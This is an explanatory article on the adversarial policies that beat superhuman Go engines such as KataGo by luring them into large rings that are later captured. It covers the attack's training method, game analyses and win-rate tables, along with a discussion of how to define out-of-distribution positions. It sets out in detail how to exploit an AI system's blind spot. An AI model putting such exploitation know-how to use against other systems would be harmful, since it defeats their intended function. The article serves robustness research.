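# Ordinary-looking positions that beat Go engines, and whether a vulnerable position is an out-of-distribution one

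## What does a Go engine learn from, and what counts as an unfamiliar position?

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. For decades it was famous as a game that computers played badly. That changed in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol four games to one. The next year it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie three games to none. Programs in the same family get strong mainly by playing against themselves, and they are now much stronger than human players.

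*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to most amateurs. It wins by leading KataGo to form a large group of stones connected in a ring, then capturing the whole group. Every move is legal, and much of the board looks like ordinary Go.

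In the most obvious sense, a position is "out of distribution" for KataGo if KataGo never trained on it. That is true of nearly every position in nearly every game, including the ones KataGo plays superbly. Many people find KataGo's failures in vulnerable positions unsurprising because they consider those positions out of distribution. They may be right, but the term needs a more precise definition, which requires a few rules of Go and some idea of what KataGo trains on.

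### Groups, liberties, eyes and races

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board, not diagonally, form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four, and adding a second stone of the same colour beside it makes a group of two with six. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and comes off the board, whatever its size. Stones never move, and capture is the only way to lose them during play.

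Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, a compact rule set for computer Go that KataGo used in training, each side's final score is the number of points it occupies plus the empty points it surrounds. If Black loses a group of thirty stones and White keeps the space, Black's score drops by thirty and White's rises by thirty, a swing of sixty points in a game that strong players often decide by one or two.

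An eye is an empty point or area that a group encloses. Here is a corner of the board, with X for Black, O for White and dots for empty points:

```
    A B C D E
3   O O O O O
2   X X X X O
1   . X . X O
```

Black's six stones form one group with exactly two liberties, A1 and C1, and each of them is an eye. White cannot capture the group, because that would require filling both points in one turn. A white stone on either point would have no liberties and would leave Black with the other, so White would only lose the stone (most rule sets forbid the move). Players call such a group alive, and they call a group that cannot avoid capture dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

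Small changes to the position can change whether Black lives. If the black stone on B1 is removed, Black has three empty points in a row. Black can make two eyes by playing on B1, but White can prevent this by playing there first. If the stone on B1 stays but the one on B2 is white instead of black, A1 still looks like an eye. However, the black stone on A2 now has no liberty except A1, so White can capture it by playing there. Players call A1 a false eye, and Black is dead no matter who moves next.

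A capturing race starts when two neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes and neither can escape, so one must capture the other to survive. In the simplest case, the number of liberties each group has and whose turn it is decide the race. If each group has four liberties, the side to move wins. If one has four and the other five, the group with five wins even when its owner moves second. Real races are harder to count because the groups may share liberties and an eye can be worth several extra moves, but a miscount of one can still lose the race. A cyclic group, meaning one that loops round and joins itself, usually has enemy stones inside the loop, and the ring and those stones can end up in such a race.

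### How KataGo picks a move

David Wu, a programmer and strong amateur Go player, wrote KataGo. At its core, a neural network takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy output gives each possible next move a probability, which is higher for more plausible moves. The value output estimates the chance that the player to move will win.

The network can play by itself, and plays well. Wang and colleagues put the strongest 2022 network, with no further computation, level with a top-100 European player in one passage and with top professionals in another. In normal use, though, a tree search runs on top of it. The search plays out a promising move, runs the network on the resulting position, picks a reply, runs the network again, and so builds up a branching tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The number of positions it examines before choosing a move is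 the number of visits. At each branching point it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(*a*) + c · P(*a*) · √N / (1 + n(*a*))

Here Q(*a*) is the average win estimate over the positions examined so far after move *a*, P(*a*) is the probability the policy output gives that move, N is the number of visits to the current position, n(*a*) is how many of those visits went to *a*, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves with a high average win estimate, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability and few visits so far. KataGo uses a more elaborate version of the same formula.

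How well the search can correct mistakes therefore depends on both outputs. If c is 1 and the search has already spent 1,600 visits on a position, an untried move with a policy probability of one in a thousand gets a bonus of 0.04. The search won't try that move unless its provisional win estimate is within a few percentage points of the favourite's. More search can correct a bad first estimate from the value output when the positions a few moves later are easier to evaluate. If the value output is wrong in the same direction throughout the tree, averaging over more positions makes the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

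In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes KataGo's training as a loop. The network plays better with search than without it, so KataGo plays huge numbers of games against itself, searching at every move. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the side that won. The improved network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to train on. Wu named the program after kata, the sequences of movements that martial arts students practise alone, because KataGo's only opponent during self-play is itself.

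A game of 250 moves gives the network 250 training examples for choosing moves but only one for predicting the winner, and Wu says it therefore learns to predict the winner relatively slowly and with a lot of noise. KataGo compensates in a few ways, such as sampling fewer turns for move training and playing more games. It also trains the network to predict other things, such as which player will end up owning each point of the board. These extra predictions speed up learning but aren't used to choose moves.

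The original AlphaZero network, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, consisted entirely of convolutional layers, in which the values at each point depend only on nearby points in the previous layer. If each layer reaches one point in every direction, information needs eighteen layers to get from one edge of the board to the other. For KataGo, Wu added a mechanism that pools information from the whole board within a single layer, and the network became much stronger. Wu writes that this helps the network take into account, for example, who is ahead or a fight in the opposite corner that affects the local one. Most of KataGo's network still works through small neighbourhoods of points, though.

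According to Wang and colleagues, an early version of KataGo beat ELF OpenGo after the equivalent of 513 days of training on a single V100 graphics processor. ELF OpenGo had won all twenty of its games against four top-30 professionals. Later KataGo networks trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 V100 days. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with 4,096 visits per move, the strongest 2022 network was already much better than the best human players.

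In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match with a two-stone handicap (two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move), apparently without using the weakness discussed here. The Chinese news report 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes Shin's plan in the deciding game as avoiding fights and holding safe territory, which is very different from building up to one enormous capture. Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had twenty seconds a move. Another Chinese report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), estimates that the handicap was worth about 17 points and reports that KataGo had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals at this same handicap, so the result makes the gap look smaller than people had assumed, but it is little evidence that humans are back on even terms.

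### The positions self-play visits

The training distribution of such an engine is the collection of positions that arise in its self-play games, each weighted by how often it comes up. This collection is narrower than the set of legal Go positions and differs from the positions that occur in human games. It depends on which moves the network favors, because the same network chooses the moves for both sides.

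Wang and colleagues expect self-play to remove the easy weaknesses. If a simple trick beats the current network, the network playing the other side will tend to stumble on it and win with it, and those games teach the next version to avoid it. But if neither side tends to build a particular shape, that shape hardly ever appears in training. The network then gets almost no corrections for it, and its value output can be badly wrong there for as long as training continues. An outside opponent that plays differently can create the shape on purpose.

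Almost every possible Go position is one the engine has never trained on, so a position's absence from training isn't enough to explain why the engine fails on it. Go has approximately 10^172 possible states, a figure that Wang and colleagues take from a 1994 work by Allis. A trillion self-play games of 300 moves each would pass through at most 3 × 10^14 positions, a negligible fraction of the total.

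Most of those 10^172 states are random scatterings of stones that no sensible game would reach, but even the sensible positions are far too numerous for the training games to cover. Suppose that each of sixty stones on one ordinary middle-game board could just as reasonably have stood one point over. That gives 2^60 boards, or about 10^18, which is already thousands of times more than the trillion games would cover. Opening moves repeat from game to game, but by the middle game practically every board is new, and KataGo routinely beats everyone on these new boards. If "out of distribution" meant "absent from the training games", it would apply equally to KataGo's wins and losses and would explain neither.

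### Out of distribution under a description

People call a position familiar when it resembles earlier ones in the respects that matter, so the definition has to specify those respects. Let φ be a rule that takes the full board and returns a summary of it. A position is out of distribution relative to φ if the process that made the training data is very unlikely to produce a position with a similar summary.

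Whether a position counts as out of distribution depends mostly on the choice of φ. If φ returns the exact location of every stone, every middle-game board is out of distribution, whereas almost none is if φ returns only the number of stones. The useful descriptions lie between these extremes. Ideally one fixes φ before looking at where the engine goes wrong, because with enough ingenuity one can always find some way in which a known failure was unusual.

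One natural way to describe a position is by its surface statistics, meaning how often each small local pattern occurs on the board, regardless of how the patterns join up. For example, we can count the patterns in every 3-by-3 window. Each of the nine points is black, white or empty, so there are 3^9 = 19,683 possible patterns, compared with about 10^172 possible arrangements of the whole board. A 19-by-19 board has 289 complete windows, so ten thousand games of 250 moves would yield over 700 million windows. That is an average of more than 36,000 for each possible pattern, though some patterns are far more common than others. Under this description, a new middle-game board generally looks normal, because it is a new arrangement of patterns that have each appeared thousands of times. This fits the fact that KataGo handles new boards well, and it is roughly what a Go player means by calling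 a position ordinary at a glance.

The other choice is long-range structure, meaning facts about the whole board that can't be seen in any small window, such as whether two distant stones belong to the same group or whether a chain of stones closes into a ring.

A minimal pair is two positions that differ by one or two stones and in one property of interest. For example, in one position a chain of forty black stones runs all the way round a white group and joins up with itself. In the other, one of those black stones, away from the edge of the board, is missing. The remaining black stones still form a single group, but it is shaped like a C, and the white stones inside have a way out. Only nine of the board's 289 three-by-three windows differ, and in the second position those nine show a line of stones with a gap in it, which is very common in Go. The two boards therefore have almost the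 same surface statistics, but only one contains a ring, and the fate of both groups may depend on it.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that cyclic groups, or large rings, are probably not completely absent from KataGo's self-play training games but are very rare. This is an informed guess from the person best placed to make one, but he gives no count. If he is right, a board with a large ring is out of distribution under a description that records rings, but could easily look normal under one made of 3-by-3 windows.

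## How do the adversary's positions beat the engine?

Wang and colleagues weren't looking for rings. They learned that KataGo misjudges large ones only after their adversary had started winning that way.

### Training against a fixed opponent

Like any Go player, the adversary can only place a stone or pass. Its one advantage is that during its search it can run KataGo's network on any position and read the outputs. It has no access to the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). KataGo stays frozen throughout, so it can't learn from its losses.

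The training process is close to KataGo's own self-play loop, except that the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns, because the aim is to beat KataGo, not imitate it. In self-play, an engine's search predicts the opponent's replies with the engine's own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's search instead draws those replies from KataGo's policy output. This matters for a move that any decent player would punish but KataGo would leave unanswered. An ordinary search would assume a sensible reply and discard the move, while the adversary's search finds that KataGo tends to play elsewhere and rates the move highly.

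This shortcut treats KataGo as if it played straight from its network, without search. Wang and colleagues also built an exact version that runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the tree, but that multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. They used the shortcut for training.

The adversary's network started from random weights and needs about one forty-eighth of the computation per position that KataGo's does. Against the strongest KataGo, it would have lost every game and learned slowly, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against a very early KataGo network. Each time the adversary won more than half its games (later, three quarters), they switched to a stronger KataGo network or gave KataGo more search. The last opponent was the strongest 2022 network with 131,072 visits per move.

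Training the adversary used the equivalent of 2,223 V100 days of compute, about 14% of what KataGo's training used, and about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. Much of the compute went to running KataGo's search late in training. A snapshot from about halfway through the compute budget already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### The first attack made KataGo pass

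Wang and colleagues' first adversary didn't use rings. A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, dead stones stay on the board, and an empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither side.

The adversary secured a small area in one corner and scattered weak stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was dominant. KataGo could have captured these stones at any time, but it passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game. The corner counted for the adversary, while much of KataGo's area counted for neither player. Playing without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its final move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its average lead at about 135 points, although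 one more pass would end the game with KataGo losing by 86 points.

KataGo's losses were not caused by its optional settings that make it pass once a game is effectively decided, as a human would, though some people suspected this. Wang and colleagues had turned those settings off, and KataGo had trained on the rules used in these games. The losses are also easy to prevent with a little more search. With 16 visits per move, KataGo lost only 8% of its games even to the version of the adversary that modelled its search exactly, and with 32 visits the attack stopped working.

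Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo by hand, so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside territory that the opponent could never take. The patched victim beat the passing adversary in all 1,000 games and was about as strong as before, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo when neither used search. According to *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, the patch was meant to keep the adversary's training from getting stuck on the passing trick. Wang and colleagues reran the training against the patched victim, and this produced the adversary that wins with rings.

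### One lost game, stage by stage

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed a typical game in detail. KataGo played Black with the passing patch and 1,600 visits per move. The adversary, a version slightly earlier than the final one, played White with 600.

White's opening was bad. By move 9 KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances was over 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human would have had a large advantage from there. On move 20 White began to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board, inside an area that Black would control, and by any normal judgement these stones were dead. Elsewhere White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which left the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects this helped White later, because Black was so strong in the centre that it could ignore White's moves there.

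Black formed a ring by surrounding the dead stones. Surrounding dead stones is often the best move. In another game, which Pelrine himself played against KataGo, he reached a position where completing the ring was KataGo's best move.

From move 74, White used its "dead" stones as the core of an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves it built a second wall outside Black's ring, cutting the ring off from the rest of Black's stones. To survive, the ring now needed two eyes, a way out, or a win in the capturing race against the stones inside it. For most of that time Black could have saved it easily. The last chance came on move 189, when one stone at the right point would have saved the ring and kept Black far ahead. Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that nothing could save the ring. The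 game went on for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

The final capture looks like this in miniature (X is Black, O is White):

```
    A B C D E F G
6   . O O O O O .
5   O X X X X X O
4   O X O O . X O
3   O X O O O X O
2   O X X X X X O
1   . O O O O O .
```

Black's fourteen stones form a ring with one liberty left, at E4, which is also the only liberty of the five white stones inside. Whoever's turn it is can play there and capture the other group. White's inner stones were dead only as long as the ring around them was safe, so a player who has already counted them as dead can miss that they are still filling the ring's liberties from the inside.

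The trap needs space. On boards smaller than 12 by 12 the adversary doesn't set up rings, and it doesn't win.

### KataGo's win estimate during lost games

In a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. By then the ring has usually been beyond saving for several moves. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change much more slowly.

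Sometimes KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning swings back and forth before the adversary captures the group. *Game analysis*, another page on the project's website, follows a game in which KataGo had 4,096 visits per move. Its estimate was 91% at move 248 and below 1% on its next turn. By move 254 it was back above 99%. It then fell below 1% at move 266, rose to 99% at move 268 and fell below 1% again at move 272. The adversary captured the group on move 273. These swings happened during a ko fight, in which the players take turns capturing a single stone and must each play elsewhere before recapturing. Whether the ring survived depended on who won the ko, so some of the swings may reflect real changes on the board, but a sound evaluation of a close fight wouldn't keep jumping between near-certain victory and near-certain defeat.

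A wrong estimate of this kind also explains why KataGo doesn't defend. If the engine estimates a 99% chance of winning wherever it plays, it rates the move that saves the ring almost the same as a move that tidies up a corner. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post with instructions for human players, describes the same behaviour from the attacker's side. While the attacker fills the ring's liberties, the engine plays elsewhere, often making the small, slack moves that AlphaGo used to make when it was far ahead.

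### What more search buys

Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest 2022 KataGo network plays better than any human with more than 128 visits per move. Most of their tests gave KataGo far more visits, and the adversary always had 600.

| KataGo's settings | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With passing patch | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| With passing patch | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
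| Without patch | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Without patch | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Without patch | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The patch is an artificial restriction that can force KataGo to play a losing move when passing would be right. In the two rows at 4,096 visits, the adversary wins just as often without the patch as with it, so its wins don't depend on this weakness.

The figures at the bottom come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 84%. But 10 million visits is impractical, taking more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and KataGo should almost never lose to anyone at that setting.

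These win rates also understate how often KataGo falls into the trap. Pelrine found that in five of the nine games the adversary lost at one million visits, the adversary had been winning and then blundered. In each of those positions, it chose a correct move once it simulated KataGo's search with enough visits, which took between 10 and 100,000. KataGo therefore reached a lost position in at least 46 of the 50 games. When the adversary does lose, it tends to lose by a large margin, because it has given away most of the board to set up the ring. *Cyclic attack*, the website's page of sample games, includes one that it lost by 282.5 points.

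Wang and colleagues tested whether more search improves KataGo's judgment of rings or only leads it to build fewer of them. They took ten games KataGo had lost and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With its original 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten. With 5,000 visits it found a winning move in two of them, and with 500,000 it found one in eight. So search does improve KataGo's play in these positions.

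About 220 million steps into its 545-million-step training run, the adversary was winning by capturing large groups that were running out of liberties, most of which weren't rings. It surrounded them with single stones that KataGo could have taken at any time, and KataGo often had until the last move to escape. This method beat KataGo without search but almost never worked at 4,096 visits. The adversary switched to rings at around 270 million steps, but it began to beat stronger search consistently only near the end of training, when its traps became inescapable more moves before the capture. In a sample of 25 wins over KataGo with little search, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save itself, compared with 8.4 moves in 25 wins over KataGo with 10 million visits.

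Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits. Each position was again its last chance to win, and it chose a losing move in all five. With 200 legal moves per turn, there are about 2.6 × 10^18 ways to play the next eight moves, so even a billion visits can cover only a tiny fraction of them. KataGo's network, which misjudges the ring, determines which ones.

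### A beginner beats the adversary, and an expert copies it

The adversary is still weak at Go. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice player, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Wang and colleagues also ran it for a month as a public bot on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ended up ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In these games its search still predicted KataGo's replies, which put it at a disadvantage against humans. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have changed much, since the adversary does poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

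The results form a cycle in which KataGo beats top professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and most amateurs beat the adversary. If amateurs could not beat the adversary, one could suspect that Wang and colleagues had just trained a stronger Go engine with less compute.

To test whether the weakness is unique to KataGo, they also ran the adversary, without retraining, against two other engines that learned by self-play, both at settings that should be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Although a sceptic could take these low win rates to mean that the attack mostly doesn't transfer, the adversary was predicting KataGo's replies while playing a different engine, and the best human players almost never beat these engines.

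Pelrine's own games are much better evidence. He studied the adversary's game records and played without computer help. *Human games*, the website's page on these matches, lists wins over both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and six wins in nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, which ran a custom version of KataGo. In the game he lost, he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

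He even beat that bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap. A professional with that head start would win virtually every game against any human or machine. The handicap also makes the trap slightly harder to set, because the engine's stones surround the bait from the start. Other players have since used the same method to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. In August 2026 Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the strongest engines by pretending to be hopeless at Go, even when giving them nine stones, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智”* (2026).

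A commenter on the forum post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* observes that once humans using the attack have a won position, they nearly always shut down every way for the engine to fight back, whereas the adversary often leaves one open. Most humans reach a won position less reliably than the adversary, though, because they haven't practised keeping a particular engine from wrecking the trap by accident.

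## In what sense do these positions look ordinary?

Almost every part of a doomed ring is familiar. KataGo placed all the stones in the ring, and they form the same straight lines and corners that appear in every game of Go. The ring is unusual because these parts join up. Counting small windows of the board shows that this changes how the board looks locally only a little, and sometimes not at all.

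### How much one stone changes

A *k*-by-*k* window fits on a 19-by-19 board in (20 − *k*)² places, and at most *k*² of these contain any given point. Changing one stone alters at most 9 of the 289 three-by-three windows (3%) and 25 of the 225 five-by-five windows (11%). Changing two neighbouring stones alters at most 12 three-by-three windows and 30 five-by-five windows. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo's network on pairs of positions made by recolouring one stone or two neighbouring ones to close or break a ring.

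An ordinary move also changes up to nine three-by-three windows, and more if it captures stones. The move that closes a ring shifts the pattern counts no more than the moves around it do.

Larger windows contain more of the structure, but the number of possible patterns soon exceeds the number of examples. There are 3^25, or about 850 billion, possible five-by-five patterns, while ten thousand games of 250 moves yield only about 560 million windows of that size. A ten-by-ten window can hold a whole ring, but it has about 5 × 10^47 possible patterns. Practically every middle-game window of that size would be new, just as practically every middle-game board is.

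### Two boards with identical counts

A ring and the same ring with one stone missing differ in nine windows, so a careful enough count could tell them apart. Even such a count can't tell the two boards below apart. Each diagram shows the top eleven rows, and the other eight are empty.

Board A:

```
. . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
. . X X X X X X X X X . . . . . . . .
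. . X . . . . . . . X . . . . . . . .
. . X . . . . . . . X . . . . . . . .
. . X . . . . . . . X . . . X X X . .
. . X . . . . . . . X . . . . . . . .
. . X . . . . . . . X . . . . . . . .
. . X X X X X X X X X . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
```

Board B:

```
. . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
. . X X X X . . . X X X X X . . . . .
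. . X . . . . . . . . . . X . . . . .
. . X . . . . . . . . . . X . . . . .
. . X . . . . . . . . . . X . . . . .
. . X . . . . . . . . . . X . . . . .
. . X . . . . . . . . . . X . . . . .
. . X X X X X X X X X X X X . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
```

Board A has a closed ring, 9 wide and 7 high, which takes 28 stones, plus a separate line of three. Board B has a ring 12 wide and 7 high, which would take 34 stones, but three are missing from its top side. Both boards have 31 stones, and their three-by-three windows are as follows:

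| Contents of the window | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| A corner stone of the ring | 36 | 36 |
| Part of the left or right side, no corner | 18 | 18 |
| Three stones in a horizontal line, no corner | 33 | 33 |
| A loose end of a line | 12 | 12 |
| No stones | 190 | 190 |
| Total | 289 | 289 |

The corners match because each board has four, and each corner stone lies in nine windows. The left and right sides are the same length on both boards.

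On Board A, there are five places along the top side where a window contains three stones and no corner. At each place, the stones can be in the window's upper, middle or lower row, which makes 15 windows. The bottom side gives another 15 and the short line gives 3. On Board B, the longer bottom side has eight such places, which give 24 windows. The top side's two remaining pieces give another 9, because the four-stone piece has one place and the five-stone piece has two. Both boards therefore have 33 of these windows, 11 for each row.

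The short line on Board A and the gap in Board B's ring each have a left end and a right end. Each end lies in six windows that contain only one or two stones of its line. So the two boards match pattern by pattern as well as in these totals. They match because the stones are at least two points from the edge, the short line is at least two points from the ring, and at least three stones remain on each side of the gap.

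The example also works with white stones added. If we put three white stones in a horizontal line in the middle row of each ring, starting three points to the right of its left side, no window contains both colours and the counts still match. The white stones are enclosed on Board A, but on Board B White can extend them out through the gap.

Five-by-five windows can distinguish these boards, because one window covers the whole gap and a stone at each end. On a big enough board, five-by-five windows would also fail on a version with longer lines and a wider gap.

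### Why the counts can't settle it

If you count the stones of one colour, subtract the number of neighbouring pairs, and add the number of two-by-two blocks filled with those stones, you always get the number of connected pieces minus the number of holes. A hole is an area that the stones enclose without help from the edge of the board, with no way out even by a diagonal step.

Board A's ring has 28 stones and 28 neighbouring pairs, and its short line has three stones and two pairs. There are no filled blocks, so the result is 31 − 30 = 1, which equals two pieces minus one hole. Board B's stones form one open chain with 30 neighbouring pairs, so the result is also 31 − 30 = 1, which equals one piece minus no holes.

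Mathematicians call this quantity, the number of pieces minus the number of holes, the Euler number. *Local Properties of Binary Images in Two Dimensions* (Gray, 1971) lists it with area and perimeter as "locally countable". Three-by-three windows therefore determine the difference between pieces and holes, but not either number alone. Closing a ring adds a hole, which only an extra piece can cancel out, so Board A needs its extra line of three stones.

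Knowing the number of holes wouldn't be enough on a real board either, because a solid one-point eye in the middle of the board is also a hole, and such eyes are normal in Go.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert (1967) studied this kind of limit in the perceptron, a machine that runs many small yes-or-no tests on a picture, multiplies each result by a weight, adds everything up and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* defines the order of a property as the smallest *k* for which tests that each depend on at most *k* points are enough to recognise it. Having more than a hundred black points is a property of order 1. Convexity has order at most 3, because the machine can check, for every pair of black points, whether the point midway between them is missing. But no fixed *k* is enough to tell whether a figure is all in one piece, because the tests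 must take in more points as the picture gets larger.

When each test covers only a small region, four pictures are enough to prove it. On a Go board they could look like this:

```
Board 1          Board 2          Board 3          Board 4

X X X X X X X    X X X X X X X    X X X X X X X    X X X X X X X
X . . . . . X    X . . . . . .    . . . . . . X    . . . . . . .
X X X X X X X    X X X X X X X    X X X X X X X    X X X X X X X
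. . . . . . .    . . . . . . X    X . . . . . .    X . . . . . X
X X X X X X X    X X X X X X X    X X X X X X X    X X X X X X X
```

Every board has three horizontal lines, one link at the left end and one at the right. Boards 2 and 3 each contain a single chain with no ring. Boards 1 and 4 each contain a ring and a separate line. No small test covers both ends, so moving the left link changes the machine's total by the same amount wherever the right link is. It follows that

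total(1) + total(4) = total(2) + total(3)

A machine that recognised rings would need totals above the threshold for boards 1 and 4, and totals at or below it for the other two. The left side of the equation would then be more than twice the threshold and the right side would not, so the two sides could not be equal. The same argument rules out a machine that recognises boards in one piece.

Minsky and Papert extended these results in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. As the computer scientist DeLiang Wang explains in *On Connectedness* (2000), they proved that the Euler number is the only topological property (one that survives any stretching or bending of the figure) with a finite order. The order needed for connectedness grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of points. A perceptron can recognise connected figures on a board of fixed size, but its tests would have to span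 the board, and it would need far too many of them to be practical.

The theorem covers machines that add up the results of separate tests in one step. KataGo's network has many layers, each working on the results of the previous one, so the theorem doesn't show that it can't recognise rings. The task isn't hard for a step-by-step method either. Minsky and Papert describe a procedure that decides whether a figure is connected by following its boundaries, remembering only two points at a time. A beginner who traces a chain of stones with a finger does something similar. But the theorem's limit does apply to a novelty measure that adds up a score for each small window.

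### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

Similarly, a language program may fail on a question even though all its words appeared in training, because they never appeared in that arrangement. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, propose a way to measure this. They call the basic parts atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. If the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Who produced Inception?" has familiar atoms in a new compound.

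To compare training data with test data, they work out how often each atom or compound occurs in each set. If item *k* has share p_k in training and q_k in the test, the overlap is

C_α = Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α)

The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Divergence is 1 minus the overlap. α is 0.5 for atoms, which treats the two sets equally, and 0.1 for compounds, because Keysers and colleagues consider it more important whether a compound occurs in training at all than whether its frequencies in the two sets match.

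A random split of their 239,357 questions had zero atom divergence and zero compound divergence. They also built splits with an atom divergence of 0.02 but a compound divergence of about 0.7. They trained three kinds of network on a range of splits, and accuracy fell as compound divergence rose.

We can apply this to Go by treating each three-by-three pattern as an atom. The atom divergence between Board A and Board B is then exactly zero. We can treat the presence of a large closed ring in a game as the compound. Suppose one training game in 10,000 contains such a ring, and every game against the adversary does. The overlap is 0.0001^0.1, or about 0.4, so the compound divergence is 0.6. With α at 0.5, the compound divergence would be 0.99. If no training games contained rings, it would be 1 under either setting.

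The rate of one in 10,000 is invented, since nobody has published the real one. Even at that rate, 57 million games would include 5,700 with a ring. Wu guesses that rings are very rare in self-play but not completely absent. If so, KataGo is in the range where the choice of α matters most.

Keysers and colleagues generated their questions from explicit rules, so they could identify the atoms and compounds from those rules. Go positions don't come with a list of atoms and compounds, so someone has to decide that closed rings count as a compound. That idea is much easier to think of after seeing how KataGo loses.

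Compound divergence has also drawn criticism in its own field, where *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) describes it as "too vague" for general use. In one set of 24 datasets, accuracy rose with compound divergence (the average correlation was 0.94), the opposite of what Keysers and colleagues found. A large divergence can mean that the test is harder for the network, but it can also mean that the training set is more varied than the test set.

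### Whole games look strange

A Go player watching one of the adversary's games from the start would not call it ordinary, because the adversary played a poor opening and, before it switched to rings, left many single stones in atari (open to capture on KataGo's next move).

Later adversaries also play oddly. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained several new ones against engines that were meant to resist the original attack. One is named for the many stones it leaves in atari. Another fills the board until little open space is left, with small groups inside the ring. A third builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. A fourth starts by passing, and in one sample game it placed its first stone on move 9.

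Counts of three-by-three patterns would probably detect some of this. If a single stone is in atari, the window centred on it shows its one remaining liberty, so a board with dozens of such stones would have unusual counts. A crowded board would have unusually few empty windows. The adversary's habit of playing on the second and third lines is harder to detect, because a complete window doesn't record its distance from the edge. Pattern counts could therefore flag many of these games correctly without containing any information about rings.

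The oddities also seem separable from the weakness. According to Wang and colleagues, the stones in atari helped the adversary's earlier attack but didn't always help once it switched to rings. Some of them made the trap too short to fool an engine that searches.

The area around the ring is the best candidate for "ordinary", because KataGo builds the ring itself out of normal-looking moves. Tseng and colleagues' atari adversary first gets KataGo to form bamboo joints, which are two parallel pairs of stones with two empty points between them. Players regard the bamboo joint as an efficient, strongly connected shape, and a single one looks normal. Late in the game, the adversary threatens to cut through the joints. KataGo fills them in to stay connected, which uses up its own liberties, and it loses the whole group.

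### Has anyone counted?

Researchers have compared small patterns across thousands of real games, though not for this purpose. Coquidé, Georgeot and Giraud (2017), in *Distinguishing humans from computers in the game of go*, used 8,000 games between human amateurs, 8,000 that the program GNU Go played against itself and 8,000 by another program, Fuego. For each move, they recorded the eight surrounding points. They counted rotations, reflections and colour swaps as the same pattern but distinguished patterns at the edge of the board, and so had 1,107 patterns. They then linked each pattern to the next one played nearby and ranked the patterns with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages.

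The rankings depended heavily on who was playing. A pattern's rank typically differed by about 44 places between two sets of 4,000 human games, by 24 between two sets of GNU Go games, and by 193 between human and GNU Go games. Random rankings would differ by about 450. Sets of 1,000 games gave similar results.

Small patterns can therefore reveal a player's style, at least over a thousand games. The adversary's style is far stranger than GNU Go's, so the same method would probably separate its games from KataGo's self-play.

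This is an inference about large sets of games. It doesn't show that the method could pick out a single board with a ring on it.

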